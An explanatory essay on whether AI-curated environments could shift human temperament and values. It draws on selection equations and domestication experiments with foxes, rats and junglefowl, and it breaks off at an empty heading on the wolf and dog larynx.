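# Could AI-Shaped Environments Change Human Temperament and Values?

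## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Domesticated animals differ from their wild relatives in temperament, and many also differ in body and brain. People produced those differences, partly on purpose, by controlling how the animals lived and which of them bred. Some writers now ask whether artificial intelligence could change humans in a comparable way. AI systems already order the posts in social media feeds, suggest friends and partners, answer personal questions and score job applications. Here, "AI curation" means AI systems choosing what people see, whom they meet, what advice they get and how they rank.

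Books, schools and cities change people too, so the question has to be narrower than whether AI has any effect. It is whether AI curation could push the dispositions of a whole population in one direction and keep pushing, until people are, say, more timid or less independent than they would otherwise have been. A sustained shift in a population's dispositions or values that nobody chose is called value drift. (Genetic drift, despite the similar name, is something else: random change in gene frequencies.)

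### A childhood under AI curation

A ten-year-old girl in 2026 may watch mostly what a video app picks for her. In a few years she may watch a great deal of it. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) found in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that roughly one in five American teenagers are on TikTok and YouTube almost constantly.

At school she gets an AI tutor that adapts to her mistakes. In *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, the UK government plans for up to eight companies to begin testing such tutors in schools in summer 2026. It wants the tools ready by the end of 2027 and expects that they could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals a year.

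Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% had used AI. Among those users, 49% had asked it for advice about their future or goals, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings said that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 12% of teenagers getting emotional support or advice from chatbots. Pew asked about half a year earlier, worded the question differently and included teenagers who never use chatbots in its percentage.

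At twenty-two she applies for a job, and software screens her application before a person reads it. Resume Genius' *2026 AI Impact on Hiring Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells résumé tools, found that 87% of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members use AI somewhere in recruitment. The most common use, at 58%, was screening résumés.

Suppose that at thirty this woman is more anxious than her mother was at thirty. AI curation might have made her more anxious, or she might have been an anxious child who liked talking to chatbots. The same problem arises in the Common Sense Media survey, where 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of children who used AI rarely or never. The organisation points out that lonely children may seek AI out. To measure the effect of AI curation on the woman, we would need to compare her with who she would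 have become without it, which nobody can observe.

### Temperament and values

The girl's temperament, her values or both might change. Temperament is a person's or animal's stable emotional and behavioural tendencies, such as fearfulness, aggression and sociability. Values are what people hold important across situations, such as security, achievement or care for others. A person's values may not match their temperament, as when a timid person values adventure but dislikes experiencing it. One can also change without the other. An AI companion could persuade the girl that independence matters less than she thought without changing how easily she startles.

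Researchers who study infants look for temperament in how strongly a baby reacts to things and how well it calms itself. *Not all babies are the same* describes these differences as biologically based but shaped by heredity, maturation and experience. These differences persist to a degree. A fearful infant is more likely to become a shy toddler, but *Prefrontal Asymmetry and Parent-Rated Temperament in Infants* notes that the correlations between infancy and later childhood or adolescence are only modest. *The complex genetics and biology of human temperament* describes temperament as moderately stable across the lifespan but open to change through conditioning.

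A trait can be "stable" in two senses. People can keep their order, so that the shyest child in a class becomes the shyest adult, or the group's average can stay the same. Children in a class roughly keep their order of height while they all grow, and personality behaves somewhat like this. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tracked group averages in eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. It used the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, which overlaps with temperament but covers more. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of a trait among individuals. Average neuroticism, the tendency toward worry and low mood, fell by 0.40 SD, and average conscientiousness rose by 0.48 SD. In a typical year, an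 average moved up or down by about 0.02 SD.

Values are about as stable as personality traits. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years about ten basic values. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank relative to the others. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that values, as rated by people's acquaintances, were as stable as personality traits over three years. Average scores can still change. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in German surveys that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

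The direction of that movement is harder to determine. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports that older adults put more weight on security and tradition and less on novelty and pleasure. But a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old also grew up in different periods. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that a comparison made at a single moment can't separate the effect of ageing from the effect of belonging to a generation. Anyone looking for an effect of AI on values faces the same difficulty.

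The evidence suggests that temperament and values both depend partly on genes and partly on environment. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. For personality, *Analysis of Serotonin Transporter Gene 5-HTTLPR Polymorphism* gives about 40% from twin studies and about 30% from family and adoption studies. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found that a polygenic score for neuroticism was also associated with differences in people's values. Such a score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its statistical association with the trait.

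A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in personality among people under present conditions. It does not mean that 40% of anyone's personality is fixed, and new conditions can change everyone at once. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose a great deal in the twentieth century as diets improved.

### Three routes of change

A population's temperament or values can shift because individual people change during their lives. Experience, illness, work and parenthood all change people, over periods ranging from weeks to decades. If AI curation made the girl more anxious by the age of fifteen, that would be a change of this kind, and it would end with her unless something passed it on.

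Cultural transmission, the passing on of beliefs, habits and values by learning instead of genes, is one way such a change could spread. The girl's friends may copy her, and one day her children will. Because people learn from their peers as well as their parents, a new habit can spread through a population within a few years. A deeper change in values usually takes longer, often a generation or more, since much of it happens as young people with different views replace older people.

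The remaining route is through birth rates. If people with one temperament have more children than people with another, and genes account for part of the difference in temperament, the first temperament will be slightly more common in the next generation. A human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years, so ten generations take 250 to 300 years.

Biologists call this last process selection, but the term applies to more than genes. Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more descendants or are copied more than others. A catchphrase that millions repeat has undergone selection in this sense, and so has a parenting style that spreads because people admire the parents who use it.

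### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a short formula for how far a trait moves in one generation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the trait's average among people who become parents, weighted by how many children they have, and its average across their whole generation. R, the response, is how far the children's average moves from that generation's average. h² is heritability in the strict sense, which includes only genetic effects that add up and pass reliably from parent to child.

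As an invented example, suppose fearfulness has a heritability of 0.4, and people who have children are on average 0.1 SD less fearful than their generation as a whole. Then R is 0.4 × −0.1, or −0.04 SD, so the children would be on average 0.04 SD less fearful than their parents' generation, a difference nobody would notice. By the figures from Wright and colleagues, an average personality trait changes about that much in two years of ordinary ageing. At 0.04 SD per generation, a shift of one SD would take 25 generations, or more than six hundred years.

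The formula also shows why breeders get results so much faster. They can make S very large by letting only a few animals reproduce, although they cannot change h² much.

### The Price equation

The breeder's equation handles births and genes, and has nothing to offer on the other two routes. A more general formula, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, covers all three:

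Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a person's score on some trait and w is the number of descendants that person leaves. A bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) and E is the average over everyone in the parents' generation. Δz is the difference in score between a person's descendants and that person. The change in a population's average score has two parts. The first is sorting, which depends on whether people with high scores leave more descendants than people with low scores. The second is change in transmission, which depends on whether descendants' scores differ from those of the people they descend from.

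For example, a population could have five cautious parents who score 4 for boldness and five bold parents who score 6, for an average of 5. Each cautious parent has three children and each bold parent has one. If the children matched their parents exactly, their average would be 4.5, so sorting contributes −0.5. If something in the children's surroundings also makes each child 0.8 points bolder than its parent, transmission contributes +0.8 and the average becomes 5.3. The population therefore becomes bolder even though the cautious parents have three times as many children.

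For cultural change, a person's "descendants" can be the people who learn from them rather than their children, and w counts those learners. For change within a life, a person's descendant can be the same person a year later. Everyone then has exactly one descendant, so the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire change.

AI could act on either term, sorting or transmission. A feed that shows one teenager's videos to ten million people and another's to nobody does some sorting, because it affects whose manner gets copied. A dating app would do genetic sorting if its matches led people of one temperament to have more children. A tutor that left every pupil a little more cautious than their parents would act through transmission, even if no pupil was copied more or had more children than another.

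The breeder's equation is a special case in which the sorting term is S. Children inherit only the fraction h² of their parents' distance from the average, so the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S. The two terms sum to h²S.

The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population whose members we can match to their descendants. It doesn't forecast either term, so researchers have to measure w and z afresh each time. Under the equation, anyone who claims that AI is changing people has to say which term they mean.

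### Why people reach for domestication

Popular writing on this subject rarely makes that distinction. One example is Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), a Chinese essay by Deng Siyuan whose title means "Is AI taming humans the next episode of humans taming dogs?" Deng starts from a widely shared post about dogs. According to the post, dogs came across what was for them a superintelligence about 20,000 years ago, and today there are about a billion of them, mostly happy and almost none working. Deng is less optimistic, because horses were useful too, and the number of working horses and mules in the United States fell from 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960. The essay ends with people voluntarily entering an "algorithm greenhouse", as wildcats once entered granaries, and handing over their thinking in return for comfort.

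Other versions of the question emphasize dependence on AI. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* suggests that humans are more likely to become dependent and domesticated than extinct. *Will You Be AI’s Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London (Jones, 2026), compares possible futures to the lives of pets, from a cat that can leave by the back door to a fish that depends entirely on someone maintaining its tank.

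The comparison with domestication is appealing because domestication is the one familiar case in which a species came to live under the care of a more capable one and its temperament changed. In a famous experiment, Soviet geneticists bred foxes for tameness alone, meaning low fear of humans and low defensive aggression towards them. But the word "domestication" now covers very different processes. Jones worries about people losing the habit of fending for themselves, which could happen within one lifetime and without affecting who has children. Deng moves from the shrinking of human brains over roughly a thousand generations to studies of how satellite navigation changes individual drivers' brains in a few years. These processes fall under different terms of the Price equation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

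The fox comparison applies to people only if something acts as the breeder. The fox breeders chose which animals would have offspring, whereas a feed determines only which video comes next, a much weaker power unless it ends up changing who has children or whom others copy. Selection can happen without anyone intending it, and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks gives early dogs as an example in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. But it has to favor the same traits for a long time, and the girl's feed, tutor, companion and recruiter may well reward different traits in her.

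The rewarded trait must also be heritable, through genes or culture. If hiring software rewards applicants who put the right keywords in a résumé, people will learn the keywords and forget them when the software changes. Change can accumulate genetically only if differences in the trait are partly genetic, and culturally only if learners copy the trait faithfully enough that it survives being passed on many times.

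Genetic selection also needs enough generations. A fox can breed before its first birthday. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so people have lived with chatbots like it for about a seventh of a human generation. Culture can change faster, since a fourteen-year-old can pick up a way of talking from a classmate in an afternoon.

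## Breeding animals for tameness: what changed

Nobody recorded which wolves became the ancestors of dogs, or why people kept those wolves. To isolate the effects of selecting for tameness, researchers have bred new lines of animals and kept records of every generation. The main experiments used foxes and rats in Siberia, and red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, in Sweden.

### The fox experiment

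The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. Genetics was still politically risky, and Belyaev had lost a post over it in 1948. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) recounts how politics nearly ended the project in its first year.

Belyaev had noticed that many domestic mammals share features their wild relatives lack, such as patchy coats, floppy ears and longer breeding seasons. Biologists now call this disputed set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that selection for tameness had produced all of them. Behaviour depends on hormones and brain chemistry, which also affect an animal's early development, so breeding calmer animals might change their bodies too. When selection on one trait also changes another, geneticists call the second change a correlated response.

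Lyudmila Trut, Belyaev's successor, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. Most came from a fur farm in Estonia, so they were already tamer than wild foxes, which critics of the experiment consider important. Even so, according to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, and only a few explored it calmly.

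When a pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it, first in its cage and then in an enclosure with other pups, where it can approach either the person or another pup. The team repeats this test every month until the pup is six or seven months old, and then grades it. Class III foxes flee or bite when handled, Class II foxes tolerate handling but show no friendliness, and Class I foxes wag their tails and whine. By the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

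The team bred only the tamest foxes, which in the years before Trut's article were 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief, timed contact with people. It also brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. For comparison, the institute kept farm foxes that it did not select for behaviour. It also bred a line for aggression from 1970, according to Šimić, Vukić and colleagues (2020) in *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication*.

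To test whether tame mothers raise calmer pups, the researchers swapped newborns between mothers of different temperaments and transplanted embryos. Simpson (2020) reports in *Fear and Foxes* that the pups behaved like their genetic parents, not the mothers who raised them. From these and other breeding tests, Trut estimates that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to an experimenter, which is close to the estimates for human personality.

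The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of this selection's strength. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.1 SD above their generation's mean, and the top 20% of females about 1.4 SD above it. Averaging the two gives an S of about 1.7 SD, so with a heritability of 0.35, R is about 0.6 SD per generation. The true response was probably smaller, since Trut's 35% may include genetic effects that parents don't pass on reliably, and no test identifies the tamest animals perfectly.

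Even so, the foxes changed quickly. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80% of the selected population. Trut considers even the least tame foxes, Class III, tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. She reports in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that the breeding had reached 58 generations by early 2017.

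These foxes are friendly to people but not always gentle. When a handler enters an enclosure, pups from the tame line compete for attention and snarl fiercely at one another.

### Fear, stress hormones and breeding

Part of the difference is when pups start to feel fear. According to Trut, ordinary farm pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, and pups from the tame line at nine weeks or later. The tame pups also open their eyes a day earlier and respond to sounds two days earlier. Together, these changes give them several extra weeks to get used to people before fear sets in.

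The delay in fear coincides with a later rise in stress hormones. In foxes, levels of corticosteroids (the group that includes cortisol) rise steeply between two and four months of age. The further selection for tameness had progressed in a fox's line, the later its fear and hormone surge appeared.

Adult levels fell too. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level was slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again, to roughly a quarter. Šimić and colleagues similarly report cortisol levels about 50% lower after the fifteenth generation, along with smaller adrenal glands, which make the hormone. They describe the comparison animals as wild foxes. Trut's control group is a more useful comparison because wild and farmed foxes' lives differ in many ways besides breeding.

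The tame foxes' adrenal glands also react less to emotional stress, and their brains contain more serotonin, which Trut describes as a leading inhibitor of aggression. Simpson adds that tame foxes have less ACTH in their blood than aggressive ones. ACTH is a hormone that the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases to stimulate the adrenals. The gene for ACTH's precursor protein is equally active in both lines, so researchers have looked at how the pituitary releases the hormone to explain the difference.

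Tameness and low stress hormones appeared together in the foxes. Lower cortisol may have made them tame, becoming tame may have lowered their cortisol, or both. A farm fox sees people every day, so if people no longer frighten it, its days are less stressful and its cortisol should fall for that reason alone.

Trut reports that tame foxes reach sexual maturity about a month earlier than other farm foxes and have one more pup per litter on average. Some vixens mated outside the normal season of late January to late March, and a few mated twice in a year, which fur farmers had tried for decades to achieve. None of the pups from out-of-season matings survived to adulthood.

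In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) put the share of selected foxes with a longer breeding season at only 16%. They also cite data showing no increase in fertility, which conflicts with Trut's report of larger litters, and point out that chronic stress suppresses breeding in captive animals. An early report from the experiment found that a fox that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early in the season. The longer season may therefore be a direct result of calmer foxes being less stressed by the same cages.

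### Coats, tails and skulls

The physical changes made the experiment famous. Patches of white fur appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that did not meet properly. Photographs of such animals can give the impression that the whole population came to look like dogs. The frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected show otherwise:

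| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White patches and curled tails became much more common, though most tame foxes had neither. The difference in ears is tiny. Lord and colleagues also note that the original reports include no tests of statistical significance, and that nobody has shown that the tamest foxes within the line are the ones with odd coats or tails. Tail carriage is especially hard to interpret because foxes raise their tails when excited, and a tame fox may be excited to see a person.

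Trut's team found that tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts than control foxes, and that the skulls of tame males had become more like those of females. But the differences in the original measurements were only about 1 or 2%, and that study did not correct for the animals' size.

Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, recorded the positions of 29 points on each of 73 skulls: 30 from the tame line, 23 from unselected foxes at the same farm, and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all from eastern Canada, where the farm foxes' ancestors had lived. In overall shape, the wild skulls differed from both farm groups nearly three times as much as the farm groups differed from each other. Relative to skull size, the wild foxes had about 7% more room for the brain than either farm group. The tame and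 unselected foxes differed in snout length by about half a percent, which could easily be chance.

Most of the change in these skulls therefore also occurred in the unselected foxes, so selection for tameness can't be the main cause. Lord and colleagues also report that the tame foxes' brains did not shrink.

### Rats bred in two directions

Belyaev's institute also tried breeding other species for tameness. The team caught 50 river otters, but only eight contributed to the next generation, and the experiment stopped. Rats did much better, perhaps because they came from a population that already lived close to people. Their behaviour had changed significantly within 13 generations.

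The institute has bred one line of rats for tameness and another for aggression since 1972, choosing the parents by how they react to an approaching hand. After 64 generations, some rats from each line went to a laboratory in Leipzig, where they lived in identical cages and had the same amount of contact with people. The tame rats showed little defensive behaviour, while the aggressive ones still attacked their handlers. *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* (Agnvall, Jöngren and colleagues, 2012) summarises other work that found lower levels of corticosterone (the rat's counterpart of cortisol) and less anxiety in an open arena among rats selected for tameness.

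In *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors*, Singh, Albert and colleagues (2017) scanned the skulls of 33 tame and 22 aggressive rats. They focused on the face because it grows from neural crest cells, embryonic cells that, according to one theory, are responsible for the domestication syndrome. The two lines differed clearly. Tame rats had flatter, wider faces and shorter snouts, even after the researchers allowed for size. Trut had reported that tame male foxes became more like females, but the tame male rats had not, and they were the largest animals in the sample.

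The difference in face shape between tame and aggressive rats is better evidence than the fox skulls that breeding for behaviour can alter bone. But the study had no unselected rats, so selection for aggression might have lengthened snouts just as easily as selection for tameness shortened them. Tame rats also have more varied coats than aggressive ones, although genetic mapping found that white spotting and low fear are not inherited together in rats.

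### Junglefowl and the fear of humans

The Swedish experiment, at Linköping University, addressed some of these weaknesses. The team crossed two captive populations of red junglefowl for two generations to maximize genetic variety. It then bred a high-fear line, a low-fear line and an intermediate line that it did not deliberately select. Chicks from all the lines grew up in the same pens, with the same exposure to people.

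Researchers tested each bird alone at 12 weeks in an arena three metres long. A person stood at the far end, moved closer in stages and finally touched the bird, scoring its behaviour every ten seconds. Calm birds walked about with their necks relaxed, while frightened birds tried to escape or froze.

Agnvall and colleagues estimated the heritability of this fear at 0.17 (standard error 0.09), about half of Trut's figure for foxes. Selection still worked despite this low heritability. The first round moved the lines by a third to two-thirds of a genetic standard deviation (the typical spread of the inherited part of the trait), in line with the 0.45 that breeding theory predicted. By the fifth generation, average fear on a five-point scale was 3.6 in the high-fear line, 3.2 in the unselected line and 2.5 in the low-fear line.

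The low-fear birds also grew larger. After three generations they laid bigger eggs and had bigger chicks, and by the fifth they gained more weight per gram of feed. Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen (2023) write in *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size* that these birds seem to eat more, too. They may simply feed better on a farm because they are less afraid of people.

It took three studies to establish how selection affected brain size. In *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017) found that high-fear birds in the fifth generation had the heaviest brains, both in grams and as a percentage of body weight. Despite the paper's title, the low-fear birds' brains weighed about as much as those of the founding generation, while the high-fear birds' brains had grown.

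In *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020) weighed the brains of 36 five-week-old chicks from the tenth generation. Low-fear chicks had heavier brains than high-fear chicks in grams, but lighter ones as a percentage of body weight. The percentages are misleading because a chicken twice as heavy as another has a brain less than twice as heavy, so any line that grows larger will seem to have smaller brains. When the researchers accounted for body weight in their statistical model, the difference between the lines disappeared.

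Gjøen and colleagues then examined 31 adults from the same generation, aged 33 months. Brains again made up a smaller percentage of body weight in the low-fear line, while total brain mass did not differ. They did not model how brain size scales with body size, so their percentage has the same weakness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to control movement and plays a part in learning what to fear. It was larger in the low-fear birds, both in grams and as a share of the brain. It had been a larger share in the fifth generation too, though not in the young chicks of 2020. The researchers expected the larger cerebellum to contain more neurons, but found that its neurons were less densely packed.

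Much of the birds' behaviour stayed the same. Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, tested the fifth generation in several other situations. The lines did not differ in how they searched for hidden mealworms, moved between food sources, or behaved in an open arena at 16 weeks. They also did not differ in tonic immobility, a standard measure of fear in chickens. In this test, the tester holds a bird on its back and times how long it stays motionless after release. The lines did differ in how much they stood alert after a model hawk passed overhead, so the selection may have affected wariness of predators more generally.

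The foraging result is surprising because the 2012 study had estimated a strong genetic correlation between fear of humans and searching for hidden food. That estimate had a very wide margin of error, and three more generations of selection did not confirm it. In an earlier test of social dominance, the low-fear birds had behaved more aggressively than the high-fear birds, so they were not gentler in every way.

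### Learning and following a pointing hand

Dogs are unusually good at following a pointing finger. People might have bred them for this skill, or it might have come as a by-product of tameness. The anthropologist Brian Hare and colleagues realized that the Siberian foxes could help decide between these explanations, because nobody had bred them to understand gestures. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the team's four experiments, published in 2005.

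In the first, an experimenter hid food in one of two bowls, then pointed and looked at the correct one. Eleven tame fox pups and eleven dog puppies, aged two to four months, each had 18 tries. Both groups chose the right bowl well above chance and did equally well. When the experimenter gave no signal, the foxes could not reliably find the food, so they were not finding it by smell. They also did no better in later trials than in earlier ones, which suggests they did not learn the gesture's meaning during the test.

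Another experiment compared tame pups with pups from the unselected line on the bowl task. The tame pups did significantly better, but the unselected pups also beat chance, so ordinary farm foxes can evidently follow a pointing hand to some extent.

The remaining two experiments used toys, and the first of these tested 17 pups from each line. When a person touched one of two toys, tame pups tended to go for that toy, but unselected pups did not. When an object moved the toy, the two lines no longer differed significantly. The unselected pups preferred toys moved by an object over toys moved by a person, as though the person had put them off.

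Hare and colleagues concluded that skill with human gestures can arise as a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. The toy experiments suggest that an animal that is wary of a person has trouble using what the person shows it, and that tameness removes this obstacle. On this reading, selection let the foxes apply the intelligence they already had to people, and added little to it. A study of foxes cannot prove that dogs acquired the skill the same way, but it shows that the skill can arise without anyone breeding for it directly.

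Two tests of learning in junglefowl involved no human gestures. In the first, Katajamaa and Jensen startled eight-day-old chicks with a flash of blue light and repeated the test a day later. They report that low-fear chicks habituated, meaning they reacted less the second time, whereas high-fear chicks reacted as if they had never seen the light before. The evidence is thin, though, because the published statistics for chicks that had already seen the light do not show a significant difference between the two lines at the usual threshold. In the second test, chicks could learn which of two patterned compartments contained mealworms, and the lines did not differ.

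### Temperament, physiology and cognition

The evidence is strongest for temperament. Selection changed how foxes, a rodent and junglefowl respond to humans, and results from fox pups raised by other mothers show that the change was largely genetic. Selection acted through birth rates, so these experiments can't show whether surroundings alone could make a population tamer. The change was also fairly specific to humans. Tame foxes still snarl at each other and low-fear junglefowl still fight for rank, so these animals are not models of general docility.

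The best-supported physiological change is a fall in stress hormones in the foxes and rats, though this may be partly because life among people had become less frightening. Other changes varied by species. Junglefowl grew heavier and rats' faces changed shape, but the skulls of tame foxes barely differed from those of neighbouring unselected foxes. Neither the foxes nor the junglefowl provide good evidence that selection for tameness shrinks the brain.

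The cognitive results are the weakest because they come from only a few dozen young animals. They suggest that breeding for tameness changed how readily foxes use information from people. None of these tests found that the tamer animals were worse at learning, so they don't support the popular idea that tamer animals must be less intelligent.

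## Why selecting one behaviour can change other traits

Researchers bred rats in Novosibirsk and junglefowl in Linköping, choosing parents only by how they reacted to people. Over generations, the rats' faces also changed shape and the junglefowl became heavier. Geneticists call such a change a correlated response. They usually explain it by pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, or by linkage, where genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together.

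In pleiotropy, one genetic variant affects several traits. A variant that alters a hormone might change both how easily an animal is frightened and how fast it grows. In linkage, separate variants tend to be inherited together because they lie close to each other on a chromosome. Selection for calmness can then make a variant for pale fur common if it lies near a variant that makes animals calmer. Pleiotropy lasts as long as the variant does, but linkage weakens over many generations because paired chromosomes swap segments whenever an animal makes eggs or sperm, which eventually separates the linked variants.

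Traits can also be correlated without any shared genetic cause. As Walsh (2023) explains in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a correlation between two traits may come from genes, the environment or both. If better feeding made some foxes both calmer and bigger, calmness and size would be correlated, but breeding from the calm foxes would not produce bigger pups.

### How large a side effect to expect

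When breeders select on trait X alone, the average of another trait, Y, moves in one generation by

R_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is the selection differential S measured in standard deviations of X. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r_G, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y, which puts the answer in Y's units.

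The formula follows from the breeder's equation for several traits, which Real (2023) sets out in *Chapter 9, Population Genetics by Graham Coop*. In that equation, selection on X changes Y by the genetic covariance of the two traits multiplied by S/σ_X². The covariance equals r_G · h_X · σ_X · h_Y · σ_Y, and S equals i · σ_X. Substituting these cancels every σ_X and gives the formula. If Y is the same trait as X, then r_G is 1 and the formula reduces to R = h²S.

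For the foxes, i was about 1.7 and the heritability of tameness about 0.35, so h_X is 0.59. Suppose, using invented figures, that snout length has a heritability of 0.5 (so h_Y is 0.71), a standard deviation of 4 mm and a genetic correlation with tameness of −0.3. Then R_Y is 1.7 × 0.59 × 0.71 × −0.3 × 4, or about −0.85 mm per generation. After ten generations, snouts would be more than 8 mm shorter (about two standard deviations). After decades of breeding, the real tame foxes' snouts differed from those of unselected foxes by only about half a percent, so the true genetic correlation is probably much closer to zero.

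The change in the unselected trait therefore depends on r_G, but the formula doesn't show where r_G comes from. A genetic correlation can also slow a trait's response to selection (Sztepanacz, 2025, *Introduction to Multivariate Quantitative Genetics*). For example, a breeder who wanted calm, small animals would make slow progress if the genes that made animals calm also made them large.

### The neural crest hypothesis

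Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, traced the whole domestication syndrome to one group of embryonic cells, the neural crest. Early in a vertebrate's development, the tube that will become the brain and spinal cord forms along the embryo's back. Neural crest cells arise along the top of this tube and migrate through the body. They become pigment cells, much of the face and jaws, the cells that build teeth, and cartilage in the outer ear. They also form the adrenal medulla, the inner part of the adrenal gland, which releases adrenaline, and the nerve clusters that help produce the fight-or-flight response.

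Suppose some animals carry gene variants that slightly reduce the supply of these cells. Their adrenal glands would be smaller and mature later, so they would frighten less easily and have longer to get used to people. Anyone who bred from the tamest animals would unknowingly select those variants. The offspring would also tend to have shorter jaws, smaller teeth, ears too soft to stand up, and white patches where too few pigment cells reached the skin.

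The delay matters because young animals learn early whom to fear. Wilkins and colleagues report that wolves accept people easily only in their first month and a half, while dogs do so until they are between four and ten months old. A dog that meets no people during that time stays fearful for life.

Embryos could end up short of neural crest cells because fewer form, fewer finish migrating, or they multiply less after they arrive. Wilkins and colleagues mainly suspect reduced migration, since white patches tend to appear on the paws and the middle of the belly, far from where the cells start. They expect dozens of genes to be involved, each with a small effect. The foxes responded to selection too quickly to have depended on new mutations, and nobody has found a single "domestication gene".

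Medical conditions show that a neural crest fault can affect several of these features at once. People with Waardenburg syndrome may have a white forelock, deafness and an unusual facial shape. Treacher Collins syndrome causes small jaws, malformed ears and often missing teeth. Mice with a mutation called Splotch-delayed have white bellies, and when researchers crossed them with another mouse species, some descendants also had shorter muzzles. But the effects of these faults are often much more severe than anything in an ordinary dog or pig, and Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that no single mutation or disorder reproduces the whole domestication syndrome and nothing else.

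The hypothesis is a weaker explanation for the fall in cortisol in the tame foxes. Cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal gland, which neural crest cells influence but do not form. The link to brain size is also indirect. In chick embryos, removing neural crest cells from the head stopped much of the forebrain from developing, because these cells trigger a signal that keeps it alive. It is still a guess that a mild shortage of these cells would make a brain slightly smaller. Laboratory mice are very tame, but their brains have not shrunk.

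### Evidence from genes

If selection for tameness acts on neural crest genes, those genes should have changed in unusual ways in domestic animals. *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* (Rubio and Summers, 2022) examined 11 of these genes in 14 domestic mammals and the bonobo, an ape that some researchers think domesticated itself. It compared each species with a wild relative, looking for places in each gene where protein-altering mutations had built up faster, relative to silent mutations, in the domestic species.

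Rubio and Summers found such places in 10 of the 11 neural crest genes, but in only 3 of 11 comparison genes, which they had picked by searching a database for the word "metabolism". However, they compared some domestic animals with very distant wild relatives: cats with leopards, guinea pigs with capybaras, and pigs with peccaries. The ancestors of cats and leopards split millions of years before people domesticated cats, so many of the differences must have nothing to do with domestication.

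Other researchers have scanned whole genomes for stretches that selection has recently made common. The results for rabbits, dogs and the Siberian foxes included neural crest genes. In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) argue that this label is too narrow because the genes do many other jobs. These include building the brain, where one might expect selection on behaviour to act anyway. The fox evidence consisted of only two genes and one gene family. Genome scans also contain no information about traits, so they can't show that one variant changed both an animal's temperament and its coat.

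### The wolf and dog larynx

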